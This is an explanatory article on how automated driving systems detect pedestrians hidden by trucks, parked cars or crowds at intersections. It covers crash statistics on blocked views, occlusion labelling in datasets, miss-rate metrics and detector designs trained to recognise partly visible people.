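# Detecting partly hidden pedestrians: how self-driving cars handle blocked views at intersections, and where they fail

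## How pedestrians become hidden at intersections

Occlusion occurs when an object blocks a sensor's view of something farther away. At an intersection, the hidden object is often a pedestrian, and the view is blocked by a stopped car, a truck, a bus or another pedestrian. Self-driving cars have this problem, as human drivers do, because their cameras and laser scanners need a clear line of sight to a person. Their software also has to recognise the person from whatever part remains in view.

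An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver, as in Waymo's robotaxis. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), a person drives, and the car brakes by itself only when it detects an imminent collision. Much of what researchers know about hidden pedestrians comes from crash studies done to improve AEB.

### From sensor data to braking

A robotaxi typically carries cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and shape, which helps the car identify a traffic light or a coat. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to a surface is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds came from 15 m away. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and Waymo rates it as effective in rain, fog and snow. *Bridging 2D and 3D Object Detection* (Ouardirhi,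 Zbakh and Mahmoudi, 2025) explains that an ordinary camera image doesn't directly measure depth, which makes it hard to separate a person from the clutter in front and behind. Lidar measures depth well but degrades in rain, fog and dust.

The sixth-generation sensor set that Waymo (2024) announced has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Waymo (2026) presents the lidar and radar as backup for conditions that limit a camera's view. This backup works well when a lens is dirty but much less well when a truck blocks the view, because the truck's side stops laser light as well as daylight. Radar echoes sometimes bounce under or around a vehicle, but they provide far less detail than a clear view.

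Descriptions of the software usually divide it into a series of steps. A detector searches the sensor data and draws a box around each object it finds, with a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold, so that the car doesn't brake for, say, a mailbox mistaken for a pedestrian. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, each a running record of one person's position and speed. A prediction step uses the tracks to estimate where everyone will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the car steers, accelerates or brakes to follow them. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges the research on protecting pedestrians and cyclists in roughly this order, from detection through tracking and trajectory prediction to guessing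 what a person intends.

Current systems don't fully separate these jobs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. A second component, a model trained on images and language, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory, which a separate onboard layer then checks. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, calls this design a hybrid that partly resembles what Tesla and Wayve describe. The chain is still a fair list of the jobs, even where one trained network does several of them.

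Occlusion causes errors early in the processing chain. A person half behind a car's hood may get a confidence score just under the detection threshold, so the software discards the bounding box. Someone who came into view a tenth of a second ago may have a box but no reliable speed estimate yet, which makes the prediction of their movement poor. A fully hidden pedestrian, one from whom no on-board sensor receives a direct signal, produces no box. The later steps then proceed as if the road were empty, unless the designers have made the planner treat the blind area as possibly occupied.

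### Partial, heavy and full occlusion

In partial occlusion, much of the pedestrian's body remains visible, such as everything above the waist when someone walks behind a low car. In heavy occlusion, only a small part is visible, such as a head above a van's hood or an arm and a leg beyond a bumper. In full occlusion, no part of the body is visible. Researchers measure occlusion with the visible ratio, which is the pedestrian's visible area divided by the area of a box around the whole body. In most benchmarks, a ratio below 0.65 counts as heavy occlusion.

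Detection also depends on what blocks the pedestrian. A truck or a lamp post looks nothing like a person, so the main difficulty is missing evidence. When one pedestrian stands in front of another, the evidence is also ambiguous, because the visible parts of both look human. The detector may draw one box around both people, or draw two correct boxes and then delete one as a duplicate.

How much of a pedestrian is hidden changes from frame to frame. A runner who comes out from in front of a truck goes from full to heavy to partial occlusion and then into full view, often within a second, and a walker in a crowd may go back and forth several times. In *Occlusion-Aware Image and Video Perception for Vulnerable Road User Detection*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies from 2009 to 2025. They describe how a tracker can lose a person for several frames and then assign a new identity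 when the person reappears. The car may then have to estimate that person's speed from scratch. They also found that the published evidence is strongest for people who remain partly visible and much weaker for people in full occlusion. This gap matters because several of the most common intersection scenes begin with a person the car cannot see at all.

### The scenes that hide people

On a road with two lanes in each direction, a driver in the right lane stops for a pedestrian at a marked crossing. A second driver approaching in the left lane cannot see the pedestrian past the stopped car, and the pedestrian cannot see the second car. Traffic engineers call this a "multiple threat". The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) analyze the geometry and recommend a painted yield line some way before the crossing. If the first car stops farther back, the second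 driver can see past the front of it and spot the pedestrian sooner. Under the guidelines, the second driver should also assume that the first car has stopped for somebody.

At traffic lights, a stopped vehicle is a weaker sign that someone is crossing, because vehicles wait at the line whether or not anyone is. A slow walker, or someone who set off late, can still be in front of the queue when the light turns green. The lane beside the queue may be empty, and a driver arriving in it has a green light and no obvious reason to slow down. A webinar by the US Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center (PBIC) describes this pedestrian as "trapped" by the signal change. The *Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System*, which sorts American crashes into types, puts the trapped pedestrian and the multiple threat in one category. In both, a stopped vehicle hides the pedestrian from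 a driver approaching in the next lane.

Buses and parked cars hide people who have not yet entered the traffic lanes. One crash type in the same guide covers people struck while crossing in front of a bus at its stop. Another, "dart/dash", covers people who walk or run into the road, sometimes out of a driver's sight until an instant before impact. *Accident risk of parking for pedestrians and cyclists*, a project by the German insurers' research group UDV, linked almost one in five urban injury accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists to parking. In more than half of those, the link was indirect, mostly a parked vehicle that restricted someone's view. In the pedestrian cases, the vehicle was usually parked legally. UDV wants no roadside parking for 20 m before an intersection and 15 m after it where the speed limit is 50 km/h or more. Double-parked vehicles block views from within the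 traffic lane, as in the January 2026 collision between a Waymo car and a child in Santa Monica.

When a car turns, its path curves across a crossing that was off to one side a moment earlier, and vehicles waiting in the side street can hide part of that crossing. Parts of the car also block a human driver's view. The American study *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles* confirmed that roof pillars, side mirrors and hoods affect the size of the zones a driver cannot see. Sensors mounted around the outside of a robotaxi avoid most of this obstruction, but a van standing at the corner blocks their view just as it blocks a driver's.

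When a dense group crosses, the people nearest the car hide the ones behind. The car will nearly always detect somebody and stop, but the danger comes when the front of the group has cleared the lane and one person behind it has not. Crossing against the red makes any of these situations more dangerous, since the pedestrian appears when the car has priority. Destatis, the German statistical office, recorded 8,191 pedestrian crossing errors in injury accidents in 2024 (*Causes of accidents involving personal injury*, 2025). Of these, 852 occurred where lights or a police officer controlled the crossing, though not all of them were necessarily red-light crossings.

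### How often a blocked view plays a part

Estimates run from 6% to 51%, and both extremes come from Great Britain, which suggests that the method matters more than the country.

The high figure comes from investigators who attended crashes alongside the police and reconstructed where everyone had been. In *Time-to-collision analysis of pedestrian and pedal-cycle accidents*, Lenard, Welsh and Danton (2018) used 175 such cases to work out whether the driver could have seen the pedestrian three, two and one seconds before impact. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues used German in-depth investigations and Swedish insurance claims to study crashes in which the car and pedestrian crossed on straight paths.

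Police records give lower numbers. *Primary Pedestrian Crash Scenarios* (Jermakian and Zuby, 2011) analysed American police records. The British government's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) and Transport Scotland's *Table P* tabulate the factors that officers noted, and the Destatis figures count errors by pedestrians.

| Source | Place and years | What the figure covers | Share with a blocked view |
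|---|---|---|---|
| Lenard and colleagues | Great Britain, 2000–2010 | 175 pedestrians, at-scene investigation | 51% at 3 s before impact, 38% at 2 s, 14% at 1 s |
| Petersson and colleagues | Germany, 2003–2022 | 1,017 straight-crossing crashes, in-depth investigation | 41% |
| Petersson and colleagues | Sweden, 2019–2024 | Straight-crossing insurance cases with the pedestrian's direction known | 37%, with a further 23% unclear |
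| Destatis | Germany, 2024 (preliminary) | 8,191 crossing errors by pedestrians in injury accidents | 17% (stepping out suddenly from behind an obstacle) |
| Jermakian and Zuby | United States, 2005–2009 | Police records, three main crash scenarios | 13% of those involved, 17% of deaths |
| Transport Scotland | Scotland, 2023 | Factors that police assigned to pedestrians | 10% (stationary or parked vehicles only) |
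| *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* | Great Britain, 2020–2024 | Vehicles in fatal or serious pedestrian collisions, police opinion | 6% (stationary or parked vehicles only) |

A good deal of the spread comes from the fact that whether a pedestrian counts as hidden depends on the moment chosen. In the at-scene British cases, 90 of the 175 pedestrians were out of the driver's sight three seconds before impact, 66 at two seconds and only 25 (14%) at one second. The American figure of 13% is close to the one-second figure, and officers may tend to record an obstruction only when it lasted until the end. The American count also includes people walking along the road, whom other vehicles presumably hide less often than people crossing it.

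Police forms are an imprecise record of blocked views. The British factsheet warns that its factors reflect officers' opinions, often formed quickly and without extensive investigation. The previous edition, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2024), shows that the coding is inconsistent. For fatal or serious collisions in 2019–2023, officers noted a stationary or parked vehicle masking the crossing for 1,832 pedestrians, but stationary or parked vehicles as a factor for only 815 vehicles. PBIC adds that nobody knows how often reporting officers detect a multiple threat. There may be no witnesses, and the vehicle that blocked the view may not have hit anyone.

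The at-scene reconstructions are the more useful evidence for someone designing an ADS, especially the three-second figure. Three seconds before the crash, half the pedestrians were within 35 m of the car, and one second before, half were within 11 m. Whether a car can stop in those distances depends on its speed and reaction time. But a system that waits for a clear view misses its earliest chance to slow down in about half of these crashes, and in one in seven it still has no clear view one second before the crash. The visibility figures are estimates of what human drivers could see, so they apply only roughly to a car with sensors on its roof and corners.

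Petersson and colleagues also examined 140 crossing crashes individually and recorded what blocked the view. Their case tables add up to 67 crashes with an obstruction. Moving or temporarily stopped vehicles account for 32 of these and parked vehicles for 12, with buildings, vegetation, signs and fences making up the rest. The researchers did not pick the cases at random, so the proportions are only a guide. For 33 of the crashes, they had pictures from the car's own camera, which are about as close as crash data gets to a self-driving car's view. In those crashes, moving or stopped vehicles caused 8 of the 10 obstructions.

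None of these figures is specific to intersections. About half of British pedestrian casualties in 2020–2024 occurred more than 20 m from a junction, and in both the German and Swedish data, only about 37% of the straight-crossing crashes happened at, just before or just after an intersection or roundabout.

### The late crosser

The following sections all use the same example. Two lanes, each 3.5 m wide, run in the same direction to a signal-controlled crossing. A truck is stopped at the line in the left lane, and a self-driving car approaches in the empty right lane at 30 km/h. As the light turns green, a pedestrian crossing late is still 1 m in front of the truck's bumper, running from left to right at 3 m/s. The pedestrian is about to pass the truck's front right corner and enter the car's lane.

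The numbers are plausible. The pedestrian runs at 3 m/s (10.8 km/h), which is faster than the average of about 7 km/h in the reconstructed German crashes but well within the spread that Petersson and colleagues report. The car is slower than most. In the crashes where the pedestrian came from the left, cars averaged 44 km/h two seconds before the collision.

At first, the truck hides the runner completely. The car's sensors detect the side of the truck, a green light and a clear lane. The truck driver is waiting because he or she can see the runner, but a truck that has not moved in the first second of a green light could just as easily be slow to pull away.

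## Measuring visibility and missed pedestrians

Researchers measure how often a detector misses people by running it on images in which human annotators have marked the pedestrians. The result depends on the detector, where the annotators drew their boxes, and which people the evaluation leaves out.

### The visible ratio

Annotators commonly draw two rectangles for a partly hidden pedestrian. The full-body box surrounds the whole person, and the visible box surrounds only the part that shows. The visible ratio is the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full-body box. For example, a pedestrian standing behind a parked car might have a full-body box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. If only the top 35 pixels show above the hood, the ratio is (40 × 35) / (40 × 100) = 1,400 / 4,000 = 0.35. This is below the usual limit of 0.65, so the pedestrian counts as heavily occluded.

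The ratio measures how much of a person is visible, but not which part. When the late crosser comes past the truck's corner, the visible strip is 14 pixels wide and 100 tall, which also gives a ratio of 0.35. That strip contains an arm and a leg, whereas the visible part of the pedestrian behind the parked car is the head and shoulders.

Many papers report the hidden share instead, which is 1 minus the visible ratio, so "35%" can describe a person who is mostly in view or mostly hidden, depending on the measure. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), which introduced a widely used dataset, gives the formula for the visible share but calls it the "occlusion ratio", although its subsets use the hidden share.

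### What annotators label and what they guess

Labelling varies considerably across six public datasets. The Caltech dataset (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, *Pedestrian Detection*, 2011) contains video filmed from a car in ordinary Los Angeles traffic. CityPersons covers 27 cities, most of them German. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) extends the coverage to 31 cities in 12 countries and adds night scenes. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses pictures of dense crowds from a web image search, so many of its pictures are unrelated to driving.

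KITTI, filmed in Karlsruhe, has no separate boxes for the visible parts of pedestrians. Its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, sorts objects by difficulty, and TensorFlow's data catalogue lists the occlusion codes used in that sorting. The dataset in *nuScenes* (2019) was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and annotators placed its three-dimensional boxes using both lidar and cameras. A nuScenes tutorial defines the dataset's visibility label as the fraction of an object's pixels visible across six cameras.

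| Dataset | Source | Size | Occlusion label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Dollár and colleagues | 250,000 video frames, 350,000 boxes, about 2,300 different people | Full-body and visible boxes |
| KITTI | *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, TensorFlow | 14,999 images, 80,256 objects of all kinds | Fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown |
| CityPersons | Zhang and colleagues | 5,000 images, about 35,000 people | Full-body and visible boxes |
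| EuroCity Persons | Braun and colleagues | 47,300 images, 238,200 people | Full-body box and a band: no occlusion, 10–40%, 40–80% or over 80% hidden |
| CrowdHuman | Shao and colleagues | 24,370 images, about 470,000 people in the training and validation parts | Head, visible and full-body boxes |
| nuScenes | *nuScenes*, nuScenes tutorial | 1,000 scenes, 40,000 annotated frames, 1.4 million boxes of all kinds | Four bands, from 0–40% to 80–100% visible |

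When something hides part of a person, the full-body box is always partly a guess. In CityPersons, annotators draw a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turns the line into a box whose width is 0.41 times its height, the average proportion in the Caltech data. Software fits the visible box around the pixels that an earlier project had marked as that person, so it involves no such guess.

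The feet are the part annotators most often have to guess. Dollár and colleagues averaged about 54,000 occlusion masks and found that the lower body, especially the feet, was hidden most often and the head least often. Suppose 65 pixels of a pedestrian show above a car. If the annotator estimates that the whole body is 95 pixels tall, and the width stays the same, the visible ratio is 0.68. An estimate of 105 pixels, which is less than 20 cm taller on a real person, lowers the ratio to 0.62, and the pedestrian counts as heavily occluded.

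Little is known about how well annotators agree on the hidden parts of pedestrians. Braun and colleagues had three more people relabel 1,000 pedestrians, and the box edges differed by less than 1.4 pixels on average for people up to 200 pixels tall. But they chose only unoccluded pedestrians. Shao and colleagues warn that their full-body boxes may vary a lot between annotators. KITTI's organisers note that humans failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the "hard" category.

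Fully hidden pedestrians are largely missing from the data. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, since the object was probably hidden or far away. The Caltech annotators kept many boxes for hidden pedestrians. Of the boxes with some occlusion, 44% were more than 80% hidden, which Dollár and colleagues treat as typically meaning full occlusion. But their "heavy" category stops at 80%, as does the "occluded" test subset of EuroCity Persons. While the truck completely hides the late crosser, a detector that reports nothing makes no error under these rules, so a low miss rate is not evidence of how well it handles fully hidden people.

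### From boxes to a miss rate

An evaluation program uses intersection over union (IoU) to determine whether a detector's box and an annotator's box show the same person. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Pedestrian benchmarks normally require an IoU above 0.5 for a match. If two boxes, each 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.6 and they match. With an offset of 15 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.45 and they don't match.

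Each box can match only once. An annotated person without a match is a false negative, or a miss, and a detection without a match is a false positive. Dollár and colleagues always compare detections with the full-body box, even for people who are partly hidden, so a detector has to estimate where the hidden parts of the body are. If it draws a perfect box around only the visible head and shoulders of the pedestrian behind the parked car, the IoU is 0.35. That counts as both a miss and a false positive, even though a self-driving car using that detector would have detected the person.

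Two quantities follow from the counts, and both depend on the confidence threshold:

miss rate = misses / (people found + misses)

false positives per image = false positives / number of images

If 500 images contain 1,000 annotated pedestrians, and a detector finds 850 of them and draws 50 false boxes, its miss rate is 15% at 0.1 false positives per image. Lowering the threshold would probably find more people, at the cost of more false boxes. To compare detectors across this trade-off, researchers use the log-average miss rate. They read off the miss rate at nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale: 0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1, 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1. At each level, they use the threshold that comes closest without exceeding it. With m₁ to m₉ as the nine miss rates, the formula is

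log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of a detector's miss rates. Suppose those rates are 40, 34, 28, 23, 19, 15, 12, 10 and 8%. The natural logarithms of 0.40, 0.34 and so on add up to −15.24. Dividing by nine gives −1.694, and exp(−1.694) is 0.184, so the log-average miss rate is 18.4%. The ordinary average is 21%.

Because of the logarithm, halving any of the nine miss rates has the same effect on the score. Cutting the first from 40% to 20% lowers the score from 18.4% to 17.0%, and so does cutting the last from 8% to 4%, though the first change finds 20 more pedestrians in every 100 and the second only 4. The nine thresholds also allow very different numbers of false boxes. With a camera that delivers ten images per second, the strictest level means one false box every ten seconds and the loosest means ten every second.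 A car runs at one threshold, so an engineer would want to know the miss rate at that setting.

### Which people count

Evaluators usually score a subset of the annotated people and mark the others as "ignore regions", where neither detections nor misses affect the score. If evaluators deleted the other annotations instead, correct detections of those people would count as false positives.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard subsets of CityPersons. The paper went online in November 2025 but has a 2022 copyright and tests detectors from that period. The "reasonable" subset, on which most papers compare detectors, contains people with a visible ratio of at least 0.65. It is divided into "bare" (0.9 and up) and "partial" (0.65 to 0.9). The "heavy" subset covers ratios from 0 to 0.65. All four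 subsets include only people at least 50 pixels tall.

Other papers define "heavy" differently. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) also uses CityPersons, but its heavy subset covers only visibility from 0.2 to 0.65, which excludes the people who are hardest to see. The Caltech limits are the same. EuroCity Persons has an "occluded" subset from 0.2 to 0.6, with a minimum height of 40 pixels. In CrowdHuman, heavy means below 0.3, so the pedestrian at 0.35 would be only partly occluded there.

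These differences can be larger than the improvements papers report. Braun and colleagues scored a detector on the "reasonable" people in CityPersons and got a log-average miss rate of 17.2% with their own settings for the subset and 12.2% with the original CityPersons settings.

### Does the standard subset contain the right people?

Feifel and colleagues criticize the reasonable subset. In one of their examples, a group crosses right in front of the car, and the subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly ahead. The subset selects pedestrians only by pixel height and visible ratio, so it can exclude a nearby person whose legs are hidden while fully counting someone on a distant sidewalk. By the camera figures in the paper, a person 190 pixels tall is about 22 m away, so a 50-pixel person is more than 80 m away.

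Their alternative uses the pixel-by-pixel labels that come with the CityPersons images. They first look for people whose own pixels fill less than 60% of the full-body box. They then check what fills the rest:

- **Environmental occlusion** means that things such as cars, signs or plants hide the person. People cut off by the edge of the image also belong here.
- **Crowd occlusion** means that other pedestrians do.
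- **Ambiguous occlusion** means a mixture of both.

Everyone else is clearly visible, and a distance limit divides these people into foreground and background. The limit is 22 m, based on the distance a car needs for an automatic emergency stop from 30 km/h (8.33 m/s). Feifel and colleagues allow 0.4 s for processing, during which the car travels 3.3 m. Braking with a friction coefficient of 0.3 then takes 8.33² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) = 11.8 m. They round these distances up to 4 m and 12 m, then add a 2 m margin and the 4 m from the rear axle to the front of the car.

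The friction value is low, closer to that of a slippery road than a dry one, so the limit is cautious for 30 km/h. It would be far too short for faster traffic. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 m, and many of the people now counted as background would count as foreground.

Feifel and colleagues also sort false positives into three groups. Some boxes have the right centre but the wrong size, and others overlap a person too little to match. The rest are "ghost detections", which have no connection with any annotated pedestrian. The researchers consider ghosts the most disruptive kind, because a misplaced box is at least near a real person.

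The filtered miss rate is the ordinary miss rate for one category of people, for instance the share of foreground pedestrians that a detector misses. Averaging it over nine thresholds in the usual way gives a filtered log-average miss rate. A further version sets the nine levels by ghost detections per image instead of all false positives. Feifel and colleagues trained four types of detector 11 times each, 44 in all, and obtained these mean scores:

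| Detector type | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The reasonable scores are almost the same as the background scores and rank the detectors in the same order, so the standard benchmark mostly measures how well a detector finds distant people. The order changes for people in the foreground, where FPN-ResNet-50 comes second after coming last on the reasonable subset. This change is uncertain because the validation images contain only 348 foreground people. The gap between 1.9% and 2.8% amounts to about three of them, and several of the confidence intervals overlap. The case against the reasonable subset is convincing,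 but the foreground scores are weak evidence for choosing one detector over another.

The same team also lowered each detector's confidence threshold to see whether it could find everyone in the foreground, and 37 of the 44 detectors could. The other 7 still missed someone at a threshold of 0.01, though never more than 0.29% of the people in the foreground, or one person in 348. But even the best detector on this measure produced 0.48 ghost detections per image at the threshold where it missed the fewest foreground people, or about five per second at ten images per second. A tracker would probably discard many of these, since a ghost has to reappear in the same place to form a track.

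The new metric has a serious gap for hidden pedestrians. Its foreground category contains only people who are both near and clearly visible. Feifel and colleagues sorted 932 people into the three occlusion categories but published no scores for those categories. When the late crosser's arm first shows past the truck, the crosser falls under environmental occlusion, however close the car is.

### How early a person is detected

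All of these scores treat each image separately, but a car needs to detect a pedestrian in time to brake. If the late crosser is at least partly in view for 1.5 seconds, a camera taking ten images per second captures 15 images. A detector that misses the runner only in the first 5 images has the same 33% miss rate as one that misses the runner only in the last 5. The first detector delays the car's response by half a second, which is longer than the whole processing time in the 22 m calculation. At 30 km/h, the car travels 4.2 m during that delay. The second detector lets the car respond immediately, and a tracker could estimate the runner's position during the last 5 images.

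Most of the datasets have images or labels too far apart in time to show this difference. The runner crosses the car's lane in about 1.2 seconds, but Braun and colleagues took one image every four seconds, so the entire crossing could fall between two images. nuScenes is annotated every half second. Caltech has labels for video at 30 frames per second, which is often enough to time a first detection, although software filled in many of the boxes between the frames that people labelled. But Dollár and colleagues scored only every 30th frame, because some of the detectors they tested were too slow to run on more.

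## Training a detector to recognise a partly visible person

Detectors find far fewer people when most of the body is hidden. *Bi-box Regression for Pedestrian Detection and Occlusion Estimation* (Zhou and Yuan, 2018) cites a leading detector of the time whose log-average miss rate on the Caltech data was 7.4% for the reasonable subset and 58.5% for the heavy-occlusion subset. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a head above a car's hood provides less evidence than a whole body. But part of it comes from how researchers build and train detectors, and they have found several ways to reduce that part.

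### Why an ordinary detector fails

Many pedestrian detectors build on Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages. A neural network turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds several hundred numbers describing the patterns in one area of the image. The first stage uses this map to propose boxes that might contain a person. For each proposal, the detector cuts out the matching piece of the map and resamples it to a fixed size, commonly 7 × 7 cells. The second stage uses the resampled piece to calculate a confidence score and correct the position of the box.

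Only the top 35 of the pedestrian's 100 pixels of height show above the hood of the parked car. If a proposal fits the full-body box exactly, each of the seven rows of cells covers about 14 pixels. The top two rows show the person, the third shows parts of both the person and the hood, and the bottom four, which hold 28 of the 49 cells, show only the car. The score depends on all 49 cells. Pang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, think this is probably why detectors trained on full-body boxes miss occluded people.

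Training only on boxes around the visible part of a person would keep the car blocking the view out of the box, but Pang and colleagues warn that it would replace misses with false positives. A small piece of a person is easier to confuse with something else. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Occlusion and Hard Negative Handling for Single-Stage Pedestrian Detectors*, name vertical structures as a typical source of false positives, and a narrow strip of a body beside a truck probably resembles a post more than a whole body does.

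The choice of training examples matters as well. About 70% of the pedestrians in CityPersons are occluded to some degree, but many researchers train only on people with a visible ratio of at least 0.65. The pedestrian behind the hood, at 0.35, would not be among the examples. Pang and colleagues tested what this rule costs by training their own detector with three different limits:

| Lowest visible ratio in training | Reasonable subset | Heavy subset (0.2 to 0.65) |
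|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 11.5% | 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 47.2% |
| 0 | 11.3% | 42.0% |

Including everyone in training lowered the heavy score by 9.7 percentage points without any change to the network. The redesigned network improved on an ordinary Faster R-CNN by 5.3 points. The reasonable score was best with a limit of 0.5, so the most heavily hidden examples may slightly harm detection of visible people. Even with no limit, that score was no worse than under the usual rule.

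The 5.3 points come from an ablation, in which researchers train the same detector with and without one change and compare the scores. A fair ablation uses the same training examples both times, because different examples could also change the scores, as the size of the effect in the table shows.

### Dividing the body into parts

One long-standing way to detect a partly hidden person is to treat the body as a set of parts, so that a visible head counts as evidence of a person even when the legs are hidden. Early versions ran a separate detector for each part. Zhou and Yuan object that computing time then grows in proportion to the number of detectors, and that hand-designed parts may not be the best ones.

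Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Occlusion-aware R-CNN*, avoided most of the cost by taking all the parts from one shared feature map. Their detector divides each proposal into five parts with fixed proportions and cuts out a 7 × 7 grid of features for each. A small network then estimates a visibility score between 0 and 1 for every part. During training, the correct score is 1 if more than half of the part's area lies inside the visible box, and 0 otherwise. The detector multiplies each part's features by its score and adds the results to the features of the whole box:

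combined features = F + o₁F₁ + o₂F₂ + o₃F₃ + o₄F₄ + o₅F₅

Here F is the features of the whole box, F₁ to F₅ are those of the parts, and o₁ to o₅ are the visibility scores. For the pedestrian behind the hood, the leg parts should score close to 0. The sum then includes the head and shoulders twice, once within the whole box and once as parts. The hood's features remain in the whole-box term, so this method outweighs them but doesn't remove them.

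Part pooling lowered the heavy score by 1.5 points. When the researchers fixed all five visibility scores at 1, accuracy did not improve, which is good evidence that the gain came from the visibility estimates rather than from the extra features alone. The ablation used only people with a visible ratio of at least 0.65, few of whom can have had several parts hidden, so the gain might have been larger with other training data.

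Fixed parts suit some kinds of occlusion better than others. When the late crosser first appears past the truck, only 14 pixels of their 40-pixel width are visible. Any part that spans the full width of the body is then only 35% visible, so the training rule labels it as hidden, even though it contains some of the only evidence that a person is there. Zhang, Wen and colleagues wanted a later version to estimate the position of each part instead of assuming it. *Global Feature Focusing and Information Enhancement Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes some newer detectors that instead use several output branches, each of which finds the centres of people at a different level of occlusion.

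### Learning from the visible box

CityPersons and Caltech already contain a visible box for each pedestrian, so researchers can teach a detector what is hidden without any new labelling. Pang and colleagues use the visible box to train a mask that weakens the features of whatever stands in front. Their detector, called MGAN, processes the pedestrian behind the hood as follows:

1. The first stage proposes a box around the whole body, hidden legs included, and the detector cuts out the 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds 512 numbers.
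2. A small extra branch calculates the mask, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each cell. The value estimates how likely the cell is to show a visible part of the person. Suppose it is 0.9 in the top two rows, 0.5 in the third and 0.1 in the bottom four.
3. The detector multiplies all 512 numbers in each cell by the mask value. The features of the head and shoulders keep 90% of their strength, and those of the hood keep 10%.
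4. The second stage calculates the confidence score from the weighted grid. With these mask values, the person's share of the total weight rises from 35% to 75%, so a score that was just under the threshold may now pass it.
5. The detector outputs a full-body box, as before, which can match the annotator's full-body box.

To train the mask, Pang and colleagues label everything inside the visible box as person and everything outside it as background. These labels are crude because the corners of the box usually contain some street, but exact outlines, which take far longer to draw, improved the heavy score by only one point. They also added a penalty for classification errors that increases with the share of the person that is hidden. Its weight is 0.65 for the pedestrian behind the hood and zero for someone in full view.

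The mask alone improved the result by 4.3 points, the extra penalty alone by 1.4, and the two together by 5.3. MGAN helped with people of all sizes, but the log-average miss rate was still 37.6%, down from 43.1%, for those more than 125 pixels tall. Such people are within about 33 m of the car, based on the camera figures of Feifel and colleagues. The mask can also fail because the extra branch estimates it from the same features that made the person hard to recognise. If the branch misclassifies a dark coat as part of the car, the mask will weaken the only useful evidence.

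#### Two boxes and two scores

Zhou and Yuan's detector predicts a box around the visible part of a pedestrian as well as a full-body box. A separate branch of the network predicts each box and estimates the probability that the proposal contains a pedestrian. The detector combines the two estimates by adding their raw scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. If the full-body branch gives the pedestrian behind the hood a probability of 0.4 and the visible branch gives 0.8, the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and 0.8/0.2 = 4. Their product is 2.67, so the combined probability is 2.67/3.67 = 0.73.

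Combining the two branches' scores helps only if the branches make different mistakes. If both give a tree trunk a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian, the combined probability rises to 0.69, which makes the false alarm worse. To make the branches differ, Zhou and Yuan also train the visible branch on proposals that contain no pedestrian, with a tiny box at the centre as the correct visible box. Adding the second branch gained 2.4 points with this training but only 0.4 without it, so the training accounts for most of the benefit.

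They also changed the rule for which proposals count as examples of a pedestrian during training. Normally an IoU of at least 0.5 with the full-body box is enough. A proposal of the right size that sits 30 pixels too low on the pedestrian behind the hood shares 70 of its 100 rows of pixels with the full-body box. The two boxes together cover 130 rows, so the IoU is 0.54 and the ordinary rule accepts the proposal, although it contains only the lowest 5 of the 35 visible rows. The detector would then learn to classify a car hood as a pedestrian.

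Under the new rule, a proposal must also cover at least half of the visible box, so this one drops out. The stricter rule alone gained 1.6 points, which brings the total to 4.0. However, raising the requirement from half of the visible box to nine tenths left too few examples, which worsened the heavy score on Caltech from 46.1% to 50.6%.

#### A visible box that costs nothing on the road

Huang, Chiu and Su (2025), in *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling*, use the visible box only during training. Their detector, VGPD, has a main set of output layers that learns to draw full-body boxes and an auxiliary set for visible boxes. Both sets depend on the same earlier layers, so training the auxiliary set also changes the features that the main set receives. After training, the researchers remove the auxiliary layers, so they add no processing time to the finished detector.

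Adding the auxiliary layers improved the score on heavily occluded people by 1.6 points and left the reasonable score unchanged at 9.1%. According to Huang and colleagues, the layers mainly prevent the detector from drawing several boxes around the same half-hidden person.

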